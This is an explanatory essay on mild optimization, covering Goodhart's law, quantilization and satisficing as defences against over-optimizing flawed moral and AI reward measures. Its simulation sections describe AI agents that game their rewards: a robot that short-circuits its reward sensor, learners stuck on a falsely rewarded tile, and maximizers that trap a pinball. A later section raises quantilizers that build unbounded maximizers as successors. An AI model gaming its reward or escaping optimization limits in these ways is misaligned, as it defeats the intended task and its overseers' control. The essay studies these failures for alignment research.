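# Mild optimization and satisficing in the pursuit of moral improvement

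## What moral indicators measure, and why pushing them too far does harm

Mild optimization means trying to raise a measure of something good while deliberately stopping short of the highest score. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, where designers worry about machines that are too good at maximizing a flawed score, but people who try to improve the world by numbers have long faced the same problem. Nobody can directly observe how much cruelty a country contains or how well its people live, so governments, charities and researchers count what they can see, such as recorded assaults, households below a poverty line, or the range of goals that people can attain. Such a count is called an indicator, or proxy, and the moral quantity it stands for is called the target.

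An indicator can diverge from what it is meant to measure even when no one is manipulating it. Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020), in *Suffering in silence*, found about 15,000 fewer reports of child maltreatment than expected over two months of the COVID-19 pandemic, a shortfall of 27%. Families were under financial and mental strain, which gave every reason to expect more maltreatment, yet anyone who looked only at the count would have concluded that it had fallen. Reports fell largely because school closures cut children off from the adults who would otherwise have reported their injuries.

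Officials can deliberately lower a poverty count in ways that neglect or harm the poorest people. Suppose the poverty line is 100 a week, and one person lives on 95 and another on 40. Five units of aid would take the first person off the count but leave the second on it, at 45, so an official judged by the count gives the money to the first. With no aid money, the official can still lower the count by taking 5 from the poorer person and giving it to the richer one, which leaves the poorer person with 35.

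Optimization pressure is how strongly someone selects options for a high score on an indicator. An official under light pressure compares ordinary welfare programmes and prefers those that score better, which mostly helps the poor. Under heavy pressure, the official searches through everything that would raise the score, including schemes nobody would otherwise have considered. Over-optimization begins at the turning point, the level of pressure beyond which the indicator still improves but the target it stands for gets worse. A maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score, goes past the turning point whenever there is one.

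Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved a version of this pattern for AI systems. In their model, an agent starts from useless but harmless default behaviour, and a single number, the optimization pressure, sets how far it may depart from that default to raise its score. Under their conditions, full pressure on a proxy leads to a much worse outcome than the default unless the proxy is impractically detailed, but for some proxies limited pressure leads to a better one. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It guarantees that a good level of pressure exists but doesn't specify what that level is.

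### Four ways for indicator and target to part

People usually call this family of failures Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to conflate under that name.

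Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score also selects for error. If the indicator equals the target plus random noise, the highest scorers tend to have both a high true value and a lucky error, so their scores tend to overstate their true value. A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate of lives saved per dollar should expect it to save fewer than the estimate. This problem affects every inexact measure, but on its own it need not create a point past which pushing the indicator higher lowers the true value. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with the observation that when indicator and target follow a joint normal distribution and are positively correlated, picking the highest score is still the best way to get a high true value.

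Disappointment can become harm when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from Arbital, five actions are each worth 10, and estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 2. Five others are each worth −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad five about nine times in ten. Adding more options further increases the expected error in the highest estimate.

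Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for an indicator leads to conditions unlike those in which people learned how it relates to the target. Among ordinary care homes, residents probably have better lives where less distress is recorded, but a home that sedated everyone all day would record the least distress. The relation can fail because it was only ever an approximation that held in the middle of the range, or because a different process takes over beyond a certain point, as with sedation.

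In causal Goodhart, the person using an indicator intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the indicator and what it is meant to measure. School closures accidentally did this to reports of child maltreatment. A ministry that wanted fewer reports could do it deliberately by cutting the staff who file them, which would lower the count without making any child safer.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. The traditional story concerns a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward and left more snakes than before. Nursing homes in the United States are a better-documented case. They must report residents' falls, and a public website, Care Compare, publishes each home's fall rate. *Nursing Homes Failed to Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a report by the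 US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines falls that put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital and finds that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report them. The figures don't show how much of this is concealment and how much is poor record-keeping, but either way the published rate misleads families choosing a home.

Restraint helps with some of these failures more than others. A moderate search for high scores stays within familiar conditions, so it avoids most extremal failures. It does much less to change the behavior of a nursing home with a reputation to protect, because the home responds to the harm a bad score would do it, however modest the regulator's goals are.

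### Happiness, beauty and whatever the measure omits

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates the turning point with a toy example. A world contains some amount of happiness, x, and some amount of beauty, y, neither of which can fall below 0, and its true value is x + y. Resources are finite, so only worlds where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 are feasible, and each further unit of either value takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of about 6.64.

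Start at (3, 3), which is worth 6. Beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximizes happiness alone, and ends near (4.25, 0), which is worth 4.25. Neth specifies no route between the two points. Here is one, on which the planner first uses up the idle resources and starts cutting beauty only when they run out:

| Happiness (the indicator) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
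| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The indicator improves at every step, but the overall outcome gets worse after the second row. By the third row, the planner has lost everything gained since the start, and gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness from there means losing two units of beauty.

The result that beauty ends at exactly zero does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of features, each with a lower bound. Increasing any feature uses more of a limited resource. The proxy increases with every feature it includes but omits at least one. The paper proves that if maximizing such a proxy settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum there.

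To prove this, suppose some unmentioned feature were still above its minimum in the final state. Lowering it a little would free some resources without changing the proxy score. Spending those resources on a mentioned feature would raise the score, so the final state could not have had the highest score. The proof doesn't assume that the optimizer is malicious, or that the features conflict except by drawing on the same resources. A development programme scored only on household income would, if pushed to the limit, use up people's rest and their forests wherever that raised income even slightly.

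This does not yet prove harm, since a state with an unmentioned feature at its minimum may still be the best one available. For example, if true value is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y, then maximizing y also maximizes true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. For every level of true value, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds on features, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, this means nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without running out of resources or dropping below the chosen level. The condition holds exactly when maximizing any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce true value to any given level, however low, provided an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. In their example of a content-recommendation system with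 four values, every choice of two values as the proxy led to a loss.

Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because of the proviso. If the planner starts at (2, 2), with value 4, maximizing happiness still leads to (4.25, 0), with value 4.25. Compactness holds, but the world has improved because beauty could not fall below zero. The condition is too strong because it excludes every measure of true value that has a lower bound, and so every moral view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we put x + y through an S-shaped function that maps all values to between 0 and 1, compactness fails, although the planner ends up in the same corner for the same reason.

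In its place Neth proposes two conditions. Minimal Balance holds when, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. By the theorem, someone who maximizes the proxy then never reaches the best state. This is a weak objection, because hardly any policy reaches the best state. Actual Balance compares the result with the present. It holds when some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds when the starting state is (3, 3), because no world without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when the starting state is (2, 2).

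Compactness requires amounts of value, so that it makes sense to say one improvement is twice as large as another. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, which may leave some pairs of states uncompared, so a person who doubts that goodness can be measured in numbers can still accept it.

Whether it is true of a given society is a factual matter. Neth believes it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and things are often the way they are for a reason. This is persuasive for a country with tolerable schools, courts and family life, but much less so for a famine, where feeding people at the expense of everything unmeasured could well leave them better off than before. The result also concerns only the end of the process, not how soon the harm begins, and Neth allows that true value might fall from the first step.

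A proxy can lead to a bad outcome even if it leaves nothing out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examined proxies that include every feature people care about but trade the features off at the wrong rates. They proved that for every state in which no feature can rise unless another falls, however little people value that state, some such proxy leads a maximizer there. In the example of happiness and beauty, the weights have to be far off to do serious harm. A planner who counts happiness twenty times as heavily as beauty ends in the same corner as one who leaves beauty out, but a planner who counts it only twice as heavily ends near (3.74, 2.74), worth 6.47, which is better than the start and close to the best. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that ruinous weightings exist, and do not estimate how likely anyone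 is to adopt one.

### Moral theories at the extremes

In ethics, people disagree about the weights to begin with. *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (Alexander, 2018) starts from surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life feels. Each is a reasonable measure of happiness, and all three would rank a rich man with a loving family above a prisoner in chronic pain. People learn the word "happiness" from cases like that, where the measures agree, so learning the word doesn't settle which measure they mean.

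Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, agree with religious believers and with deontologists, who put duties and rules first, that giving to the poor is good and stealing from them is bad. They agree because they learned from the same ordinary cases. But a utilitarian who took that view to its extreme would fill the universe with drugged rats in bliss, while a believer who took faith to its extreme would devote all of time to songs of praise. Alexander compares this to the rail map of the San Francisco Bay Area, where several lines share a track for many stations. Passengers who stay on the shared track don't need to know which line they are on, but after it the lines split towards opposite ends of the region.

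The statistical fact behind the essay's title is that the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arm, though that person's arm is still strong. The rail map illustrates the stronger claim that the best world by one moral theory may be an abomination by another. Alexander admits that the comparison of grip and arm strength does not capture this.

The difficulty also affects people who believe in moral facts but are unsure which theory states them, since they have no more guidance than subjectivists, who hold that morality depends on what human beings make of it. Alexander concedes too much by confining the difficulty to subjectivists and saying that anyone who believes in moral facts can simply do what is actually right.

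In *Reflecting on the Last Year*, Ord (2023) illustrated the predicament with a graph. He was speaking to effective altruists, who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. The graph plots the goodness of the outcome against optimization pressure when someone is maximizing total happiness. Judged by total happiness alone, outcomes keep improving, with diminishing returns. Judged by a theory in which other things matter too, outcomes improve at first but get worse near full optimization, because the maximizer is giving up those other things for slightly more happiness.

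Ord's curve is an illustration that isn't based on data. But the table of happiness and beauty has the same shape, because the first gains in happiness sacrifice little or no beauty, while later gains sacrifice more and more beauty for the same increase in happiness. The curve would not turn down if the other goods never competed with happiness, but that is unlikely for most goods people care about, such as fairness or privacy.

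Ord concludes that any moral uncertainty is a reason to stop short of the maximum. A convinced utilitarian also has a reason to stop short, at least when working with people who have other ideas of the good, since maximizing fully would destroy what they value for a small gain. Ord thinks the sacrifice is modest, because saving 99 lives when one could have saved 100 still achieves most of the possible good.

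Arbital lists mild optimization as a direct remedy for Goodhart's curse, but warns that if the definition of "mild" has a loophole, a strong enough search may find that too. Much therefore depends on how the agent limits its optimization. In quantilization, the agent chooses at random among the better-scoring options in a trusted range, such as the things people ordinarily do. In satisficing, it accepts an option that meets a threshold without looking for the best one. An optimization budget sets a fixed limit on the search effort, training time or distance from ordinary behaviour that may go into raising the score. A looser, related method, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop once things seem to be getting worse. The alternative to all of these is to keep maximizing but use a better measure, one that includes what the old one omitted and allows for error in what remains.

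## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better ordinary options

A ministry that wants less abuse in its care homes could search every conceivable policy for the one that would result in the least recorded abuse. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, proposed quantilization as a milder way for AI systems to choose actions. An agent that uses it, which Taylor called a quantilizer, picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth or hundredth of the things people ordinarily do.

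A random draw from a large group usually passes over the option with the highest score, but it will probably also miss any one bad option that owes its high score to an error. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system told to reduce cancer. The system could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness that kills them first. People almost never do this on purpose, so a draw weighted by what people do will rarely produce it, however well it scores.

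### The procedure

A quantilizer needs an indicator, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution. The base distribution gives each option a probability, and someone must have reason to think the distribution is mostly harmless.

1. Sort the options by their expected score on the indicator.
2. Starting from the top, add up the base probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. Discard every option below that point. If the last option takes the total past q, keep only as much of its probability as fits.
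4. Divide the remaining probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw one option.

Suppose that ministers faced with abuse in care homes silence whistleblowers 5% of the time, add inspectors 30% of the time, and otherwise do things that score worse. Silencing whistleblowers scores best. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 picks at random from the top 20% of this distribution, in which silencing whistleblowers takes up 5 percentage points and adding inspectors takes up the other 15. It therefore adds inspectors 75% of the time and silences whistleblowers 25% of the time, five times as often as the ministers do.

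At q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among things people sometimes do.

### A thousand policies

In the next example, the harmful option is much rarer. A ministry has 1,000 equally likely policies, ranked by recorded abuse. For 999 of them, the record is accurate, and their true gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The remaining policy suppresses reporting, so it appears to gain 101, just above all the others, but its true value is −500.

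| Fraction q | Policies in the draw | Chance of suppression | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random pick) | 1,000 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2% | 74 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1% | 89 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| 0.001 (maximizer) | 1 | 100% | −500 |

Keeping about 109 policies is best, though barely better than keeping 100. A ministry that narrows the field to 12 does no better than one that ignores the ranking, and a ministry that narrows it to five should expect to do harm.

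### The bound on hidden costs

The hidden cost of an option is the amount by which its score overstates its true value. In the example, it is 601 for the suppression policy and 0 for the others. D(a) is the base probability of an option a, Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and c(a) is its hidden cost, which we assume is never negative.

No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, that is, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Options above the cut-off get exactly D(a)/q, and options below it get nothing. The option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is also at most D(a)/q because the option's base probability is enough to bring the running total to q.

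Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody knows which options carry the cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, says the main attraction of quantilizers is that the designer can trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it.

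The ministry's example is the worst case the bound allows. Ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden cost of 0.601. Drawing from the top tenth raises it exactly tenfold, to 6.01, because the entire cost comes from an option in that tenth.

An agent can get the same protection without listing every option. *explained simply quantilizers*, a forum page, suggests sampling from a model that predicts what people would do, such as a language model before any training on rewards, and choosing among the best samples. If the agent draws ten samples and takes the best, it can choose an option only if that option is among the ten. The chance of that is at most ten times the option's base probability, so the bound for q = 0.1 also holds.

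Taylor also proved that no other procedure does better when the cost function is unknown. If a procedure makes some option t times likelier than it is in the base distribution, the hidden cost could all fall on that option, making the procedure's expected cost t times the base cost. To guarantee an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base cost, a procedure must therefore never make any option more than 1/q times likelier. Among procedures that respect this cap, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it gives the best-scoring options as much probability as the cap allows and gives the rest none.

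*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies three kinds of agent that lack this guarantee. The first is an agent that ever picks something outside the base distribution, because an option nobody ordinarily takes can do any amount of harm without affecting the base average. The second is an agent that subtracts a penalty for unusual behaviour and then takes the single best option, if the options form a continuum, because any single point then has a base probability of zero. The third is an agent constrained only by a limit on KL divergence, which restricts the average shift in probability but not the largest one.

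### Tests in simulation

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that learn from rewards, some of which are false. One example is a household robot that reads the maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. They proved that without some assumption about which rewards are false, or how, no agent can guarantee to lose less than half of what the worst agent could lose.

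"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" assumes that false rewards are rare and good situations plentiful, and describes an agent that picks at random among all situations with an observed reward above a threshold. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share f of situations have false rewards. The paper assumes that at least a share 1 − δ of situations lie above a threshold δ, so at most f/(1 − δ) of the agent's choices are false, and the rest are worth at least δ. The best threshold is 1 − √f, which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √f)². If one situation in 1,000 is false, the agent's average reward is at most about 0.06 below the maximum of 1.

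The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The true reward was 0.9 on each of one, two or four goal tiles and 0.1 on empty tiles. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest learned value, and softmax is a variant that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward.

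| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the false tile. The quantilizers did far better on average, although single runs varied widely because an agent that drew the false tile stayed there. The same tiles, the goals and the false one, pass all three thresholds, so choosing evenly among them should give averages of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results with two and four goals roughly match this. The results with one goal are lower than expected, especially at 0.8, the theorem's recommended threshold. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this grid, where good tiles are scarce.

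Everitt and colleagues also showed that it matters what the agent randomizes over. If many different actions lead to the same false reward, a random choice among high-scoring actions will mostly pick from those. This could easily happen to the ministry. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 policies are variants of suppression and all 20 score at the top. A random pick from all 1,000 is then worth about 39 on average, but a draw from the top tenth is worth about −23. The bound still holds, but the hidden harm from ordinary behaviour is now 20 times what it was before.

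Carey tested quantilization on harder problems, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to keep moving without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce for ever. Carey collected 901 attempts at Mountain Car, about 3,800 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball, and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction q of attempts by proxy score, for several values of q down to 0.01. For comparison, Carey also trained networks to imitate all the attempts and reinforcement learners to maximize the proxy.

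In all three games, the maximizers reached high proxy scores but low true scores, and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers' results against plain imitation were disappointing. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than imitation, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. Small samples may partly explain the weaker results, since the top hundredth of 380 games is about four games. The paper's abstract states that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it outperformed the imitation baseline only in Hopper.

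*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes exact results for close relatives of quantilizing in a toy system with five possible outputs, whose base distribution earns a true reward of 0.31. With a proxy that overrated bad but rare outputs, true reward rose to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 as probability shifted gradually towards high scores. With another proxy, whose largest error was on an output that was already common, true reward fell from the start, both under gradual shifting and when drawing several samples and keeping the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer has the same weakness, because it can't dilute a harm that is already common among ordinary options. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that weaker optimization does not repair a measure that was already unreliable.

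*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies how the average true value of the top-scoring options, the quantity that matters for a quantilizer, changes as the selected fraction shrinks. For the distributions it covers, stricter selection keeps helping if extreme real successes are more common than extreme measurement errors. If extreme errors are more common, stricter selection gains less and less, and in the worst cases it lowers the average true value.

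### When quantilizing gives the best guarantee

The proof of the bound assumes that an option may be worse than its score indicates but never better. Carey dropped this assumption and supposed only that ordinary behaviour loses, on average, at most some amount k through things the indicator leaves out.

If hidden losses can be of any size but hidden gains have an upper limit, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, though a weaker one. If hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains don't, one of two other approaches is always better than quantilizing: maximizing and accepting the largest possible loss, or copying ordinary behaviour and accepting a loss of k. If both can be of any size, only copying ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee.

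Hidden gains are a problem because they can offset hidden losses in the average. Suppose care-home staff spend half their discretionary time talking with residents, which does 50 units of unrecorded good, and half on mild sedation, which does 50 units of unrecorded harm. The two cancel on average, so k is 0. But sedation lowers recorded distress more, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 drops the conversations and keeps the sedation, at a hidden cost of 50. This is perhaps the theorem's most serious limit when the indicator is a moral one, because much of the good in ordinary conduct goes unrecorded.

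The guarantee is also useful only if ordinary policies carry little expected harm. A limit of ten times a small harm may be tolerable, but a limit of ten times a real risk of catastrophe is not. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. There is also the large, separate question of where to get a base distribution suited to moral choices.

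### Choosing q

Taylor's theorem doesn't determine q, so the designer has to choose it. In the ministry's case, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 raises the expected score from 50 to 95 and the hidden cost from 0.6 to 6, which is an excellent trade. Lowering q further to 0.01 raises the score by less than 5 but adds 54 to the hidden cost.

If the ministry knew k, the average amount by which its records overstate the value of ordinary policies, it could calculate the best q. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top fraction q has an average score of 100 − 50q, and its average true value is guaranteed to be at least 100 − 50q − k/q. This guaranteed minimum is highest when q = √(k/50). For k = 0.6, q is 0.11, the same answer as counting policies one by one. For k = 5, q is 0.32, so a ministry with worse records should select less strictly.

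Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) develops this idea for AI systems that are uncertain what people value. Developers first test the system's estimates on cases held back from training to set an upper limit on their error for ordinary options. They then consider every set of true values compatible with that limit, allowing for selection to amplify the error by up to 1/q, and choose the probabilities of picking each option that give the best worst case. If the limit applies to the average size of the error, the solution is always a quantilizer. Gillen prefers to measure error by how much probability the system gave to the truth. With that measure, the solution sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring options, because their estimates are too noisy to trust.

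Rare disasters are hard to capture this way. If the ministry audits 100 of its 1,000 policies at random, nine times in ten it will miss the suppression policy, put k at 0 and conclude that it may as well maximize. But 100 clean audits are compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 28 suppression policies. If the ministry allows for that many, k could be as high as 17 and q rises to about 0.6, so it gives up much of what it could have gained from the ranking.

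One reader of Gillen's post worried that people will always be tempted to optimize a little harder, and will notice that they have gone too far only afterwards. The example of the thousand policies shows how this could happen. At q = 0.01, nine draws in ten produce a policy truly worth almost 100, which is better than the typical result at q = 0.1. An official who lowered q would probably see real improvement, year after year, before drawing the policy that brought suppression. Gillen replied that people may be less inclined to tamper with a calculated q than with one somebody picked by hand. That is a modest hope, and Gillen concedes in the post that people will be tempted to bypass the limit on capability.

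### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 selects about as strongly as ten yes-or-no choices, since halving 1,024 options ten times leaves one. For any q, the number of choices, or bits, is log₂(1/q). In a 2021 post listed in GreaterWrong's forum index *Quantilization*, the pseudonymous itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is therefore equivalent to a maximizer that may output only that many bits.

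A quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ and a maximizer limited to about n bits of output score about equally well, give or take a fixed number of bits. About 2ⁿ strategies have descriptions n bits long, so the best of them is roughly one in 2ⁿ, and the quantilizer will find something as good. Conversely, about one in 2ⁿ strategies in a long random list belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, and the maximizer needs only about n bits to give its position in the list. The post counts this against quantilizers, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by limiting its output and were not satisfied with that.

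The equivalence is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion doesn't follow, because the danger depends on what the bits select from. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 makes coffee more reliably than they do. So does a maximizer that may choose only among four samples of human steering, which takes two bits, and neither does anything a person wouldn't do. Taylor's bound also applies to the maximizer, since it can't choose an option outside its samples. There is no such guarantee when ten bits select among all possible computer programs. The power-seeking theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) apply to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over all available outcomes.

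### Successors

*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. A ministry that draws its policies at random from the top tenth might happen to found an agency with orders to cut recorded abuse as far as possible, and that agency would then maximize on the ministry's behalf.

MIRI reports the reply that delegating to a maximizer is itself unusual, so a quantilizer will seldom do it. The bound implies that if one minister in 10,000 would found such an agency, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 founds one at most one time in 100. But this reply holds only while the base probability is tiny, and governments quite often set up agencies with numerical targets, just as programmers routinely write software that maximizes something. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, and suggests an additional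 penalty on plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer should need. A commenter replied that quantilizers can be stable and pointed to forthcoming work by Alex Appel.

### Repeated choices

A quantilizer's risk accumulates with repeated use. At q = 0.1, the ministry has a 1% chance of drawing the suppression policy. If it draws afresh every year for 20 years, the chance of drawing that policy at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Picking at random from all the ordinary options would have carried a risk of about 2%, so the quantilizer's risk is still within ten times the ordinary risk. But a ministry that accepted a 1% risk may not accept 18%, especially if the damage is permanent.

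The problem gets much worse when the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose abuse comes to light through ten channels, such as inspectors, doctors and a telephone hotline. Closing one channel does little harm while the others are open. An ordinary minister has a one-in-ten chance of closing one in any year, and nothing else improves the record as much. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore closes a channel every year, and after ten years none are left. Each closure is only ten times more likely than usual, but ordinary ministers would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of closing a channel every year for ten years.

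The ministry could avoid this by ranking whole ten-year plans and drawing one at random from the top tenth, so that no plan becomes more than ten times likelier than it ordinarily is. This makes selection much weaker. Spread evenly over the decade, it amounts to discarding only the worst fifth of the options each year. Gillen suggests building the plan step by step, drawing each step in light of the earlier ones, so that the agent selects more strictly where its choices don't interact. A reader doubted that real plans often divide into such independent parts.

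Vanessa Kosoy gave a more exact treatment in 2018, in posts also listed on GreaterWrong. Kosoy attaches an unknown penalty to each state of the world and assumes a limit on the average penalty under ordinary behaviour. The policy with the best guarantee then maximizes the average score minus a deduction. The deduction is set by the largest ratio, across all states, between the share of time the agent spends in a state and the share that ordinary behaviour spends there. A ministry that has closed all ten channels is in a state that ordinary ministries almost never reach, so the deduction is enormous, even though every step on the way looked routine. Kosoy also proved that a computer can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than maximizing. But the calculation needs a complete model of how each action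 changes the world, and no ministry has such a model for its care homes.

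## Satisficing: aiming for good enough

To quantilize, a ministry has to know roughly how likely each ordinary policy is. A simpler way to optimize less is to decide in advance what result would be good enough, look at policies one at a time, and adopt the first that reaches it. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. He wanted to explain how people choose when they can't list their options or work out all the consequences, and wasn't concerned with flawed measures.

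### A rule for stopping a search

Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, gave the example of someone selling a house who would accept any offer of at least $15,000. A rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon pointed out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must take or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller can then tell whether an offer meets the threshold, but not whether it is the best that will come. The rule also saves a great deal of thought. Simon tried it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, and Simon needed to examine fewer than 100.

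In his Nobel lecture in economics, Simon (1978) recalled meeting the problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together and seemed to agree on the objectives, yet they constantly quarrelled over whether to spend money on maintenance or on play supervision. The textbook solution was to compare what an extra dollar achieved in each, but they couldn't, because nobody could measure what a playground achieves. In such cases, Simon argued, people judge decisions by a more tangible subgoal (in effect, an indicator), and their experience and self-interest influence which one they pick.

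Simon thought planners could either find the best solution for a simplified model of the world or find a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach was better in general. A government that maximizes household income has found the best solution for a world in which only income matters. If it settles for a satisfactory income, it can also consider other things.

How well the rule protects against a bad indicator depends on the order in which options come up. In the earlier example of the ministry with 1,000 policies, suppressing reports has the highest score, 101, but a true value of −500. Suppose the ministry examines the policies in random order and adopts the first to reach its threshold.

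| Threshold | Policies that pass | Chance of suppression | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 49 |
| 90 | 101 | 1% | 89 |
| 99 | 11 | 9% | 45 |
| 100.5 | 1 | 100% | −500 |

With a threshold of 90, the ministry looks at about ten policies before it stops, and it is in effect a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Taking the first acceptable option from a random sequence amounts to drawing at random from all the acceptable options, so Taylor's bound holds, with q equal to the share of policies that pass.

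But civil servants don't think of policies in random order. They probably start with cheap, quick ones, such as closing a complaints hotline. If that is the first policy they consider, they will adopt it at any of these thresholds.

Thresholds also change. Simon reported that psychologists had found that people's aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He thought that in the long run a satisficer with shifting aspirations might choose as a maximizer would, once the effort of searching is counted. That is a problem when the score is inaccurate. A ministry that easily reaches 90 one year, and so asks for 99 the next and then for 100.5, ends up with the suppression policy.

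### Good enough as a moral standard

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and most have held that only the act with the best results is right. That makes it wrong to go to the cinema whenever the money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed satisficing as an alternative, in which an act is right if its results are good enough. *Progressive Consequentialism* (Jamieson and Elliot, 2009) illustrates the appeal of this view with someone who spends six nights a week building houses for a charity and the seventh watching television. Few people would criticize the volunteer for taking that night off.

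In *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". In absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of goodness. In comparative satisficing, it is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best the agent could bring about. Under the absolute-level view, a rich country with little poverty might already be above the fixed level and so have no duty to do more, even if it could easily halve the poverty that remains. Under the comparative view, it would have a duty to reduce that poverty.

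In a famine, by contrast, every available option may fall short of the fixed level. One version of the absolute view then requires the agent to maximize, so the restraint disappears in the most desperate situations. That may be tolerable in a famine, where food matters more than almost anything a measure of hunger leaves out. Maximizing is more worrying when the threshold is out of reach only because somebody set it too high.

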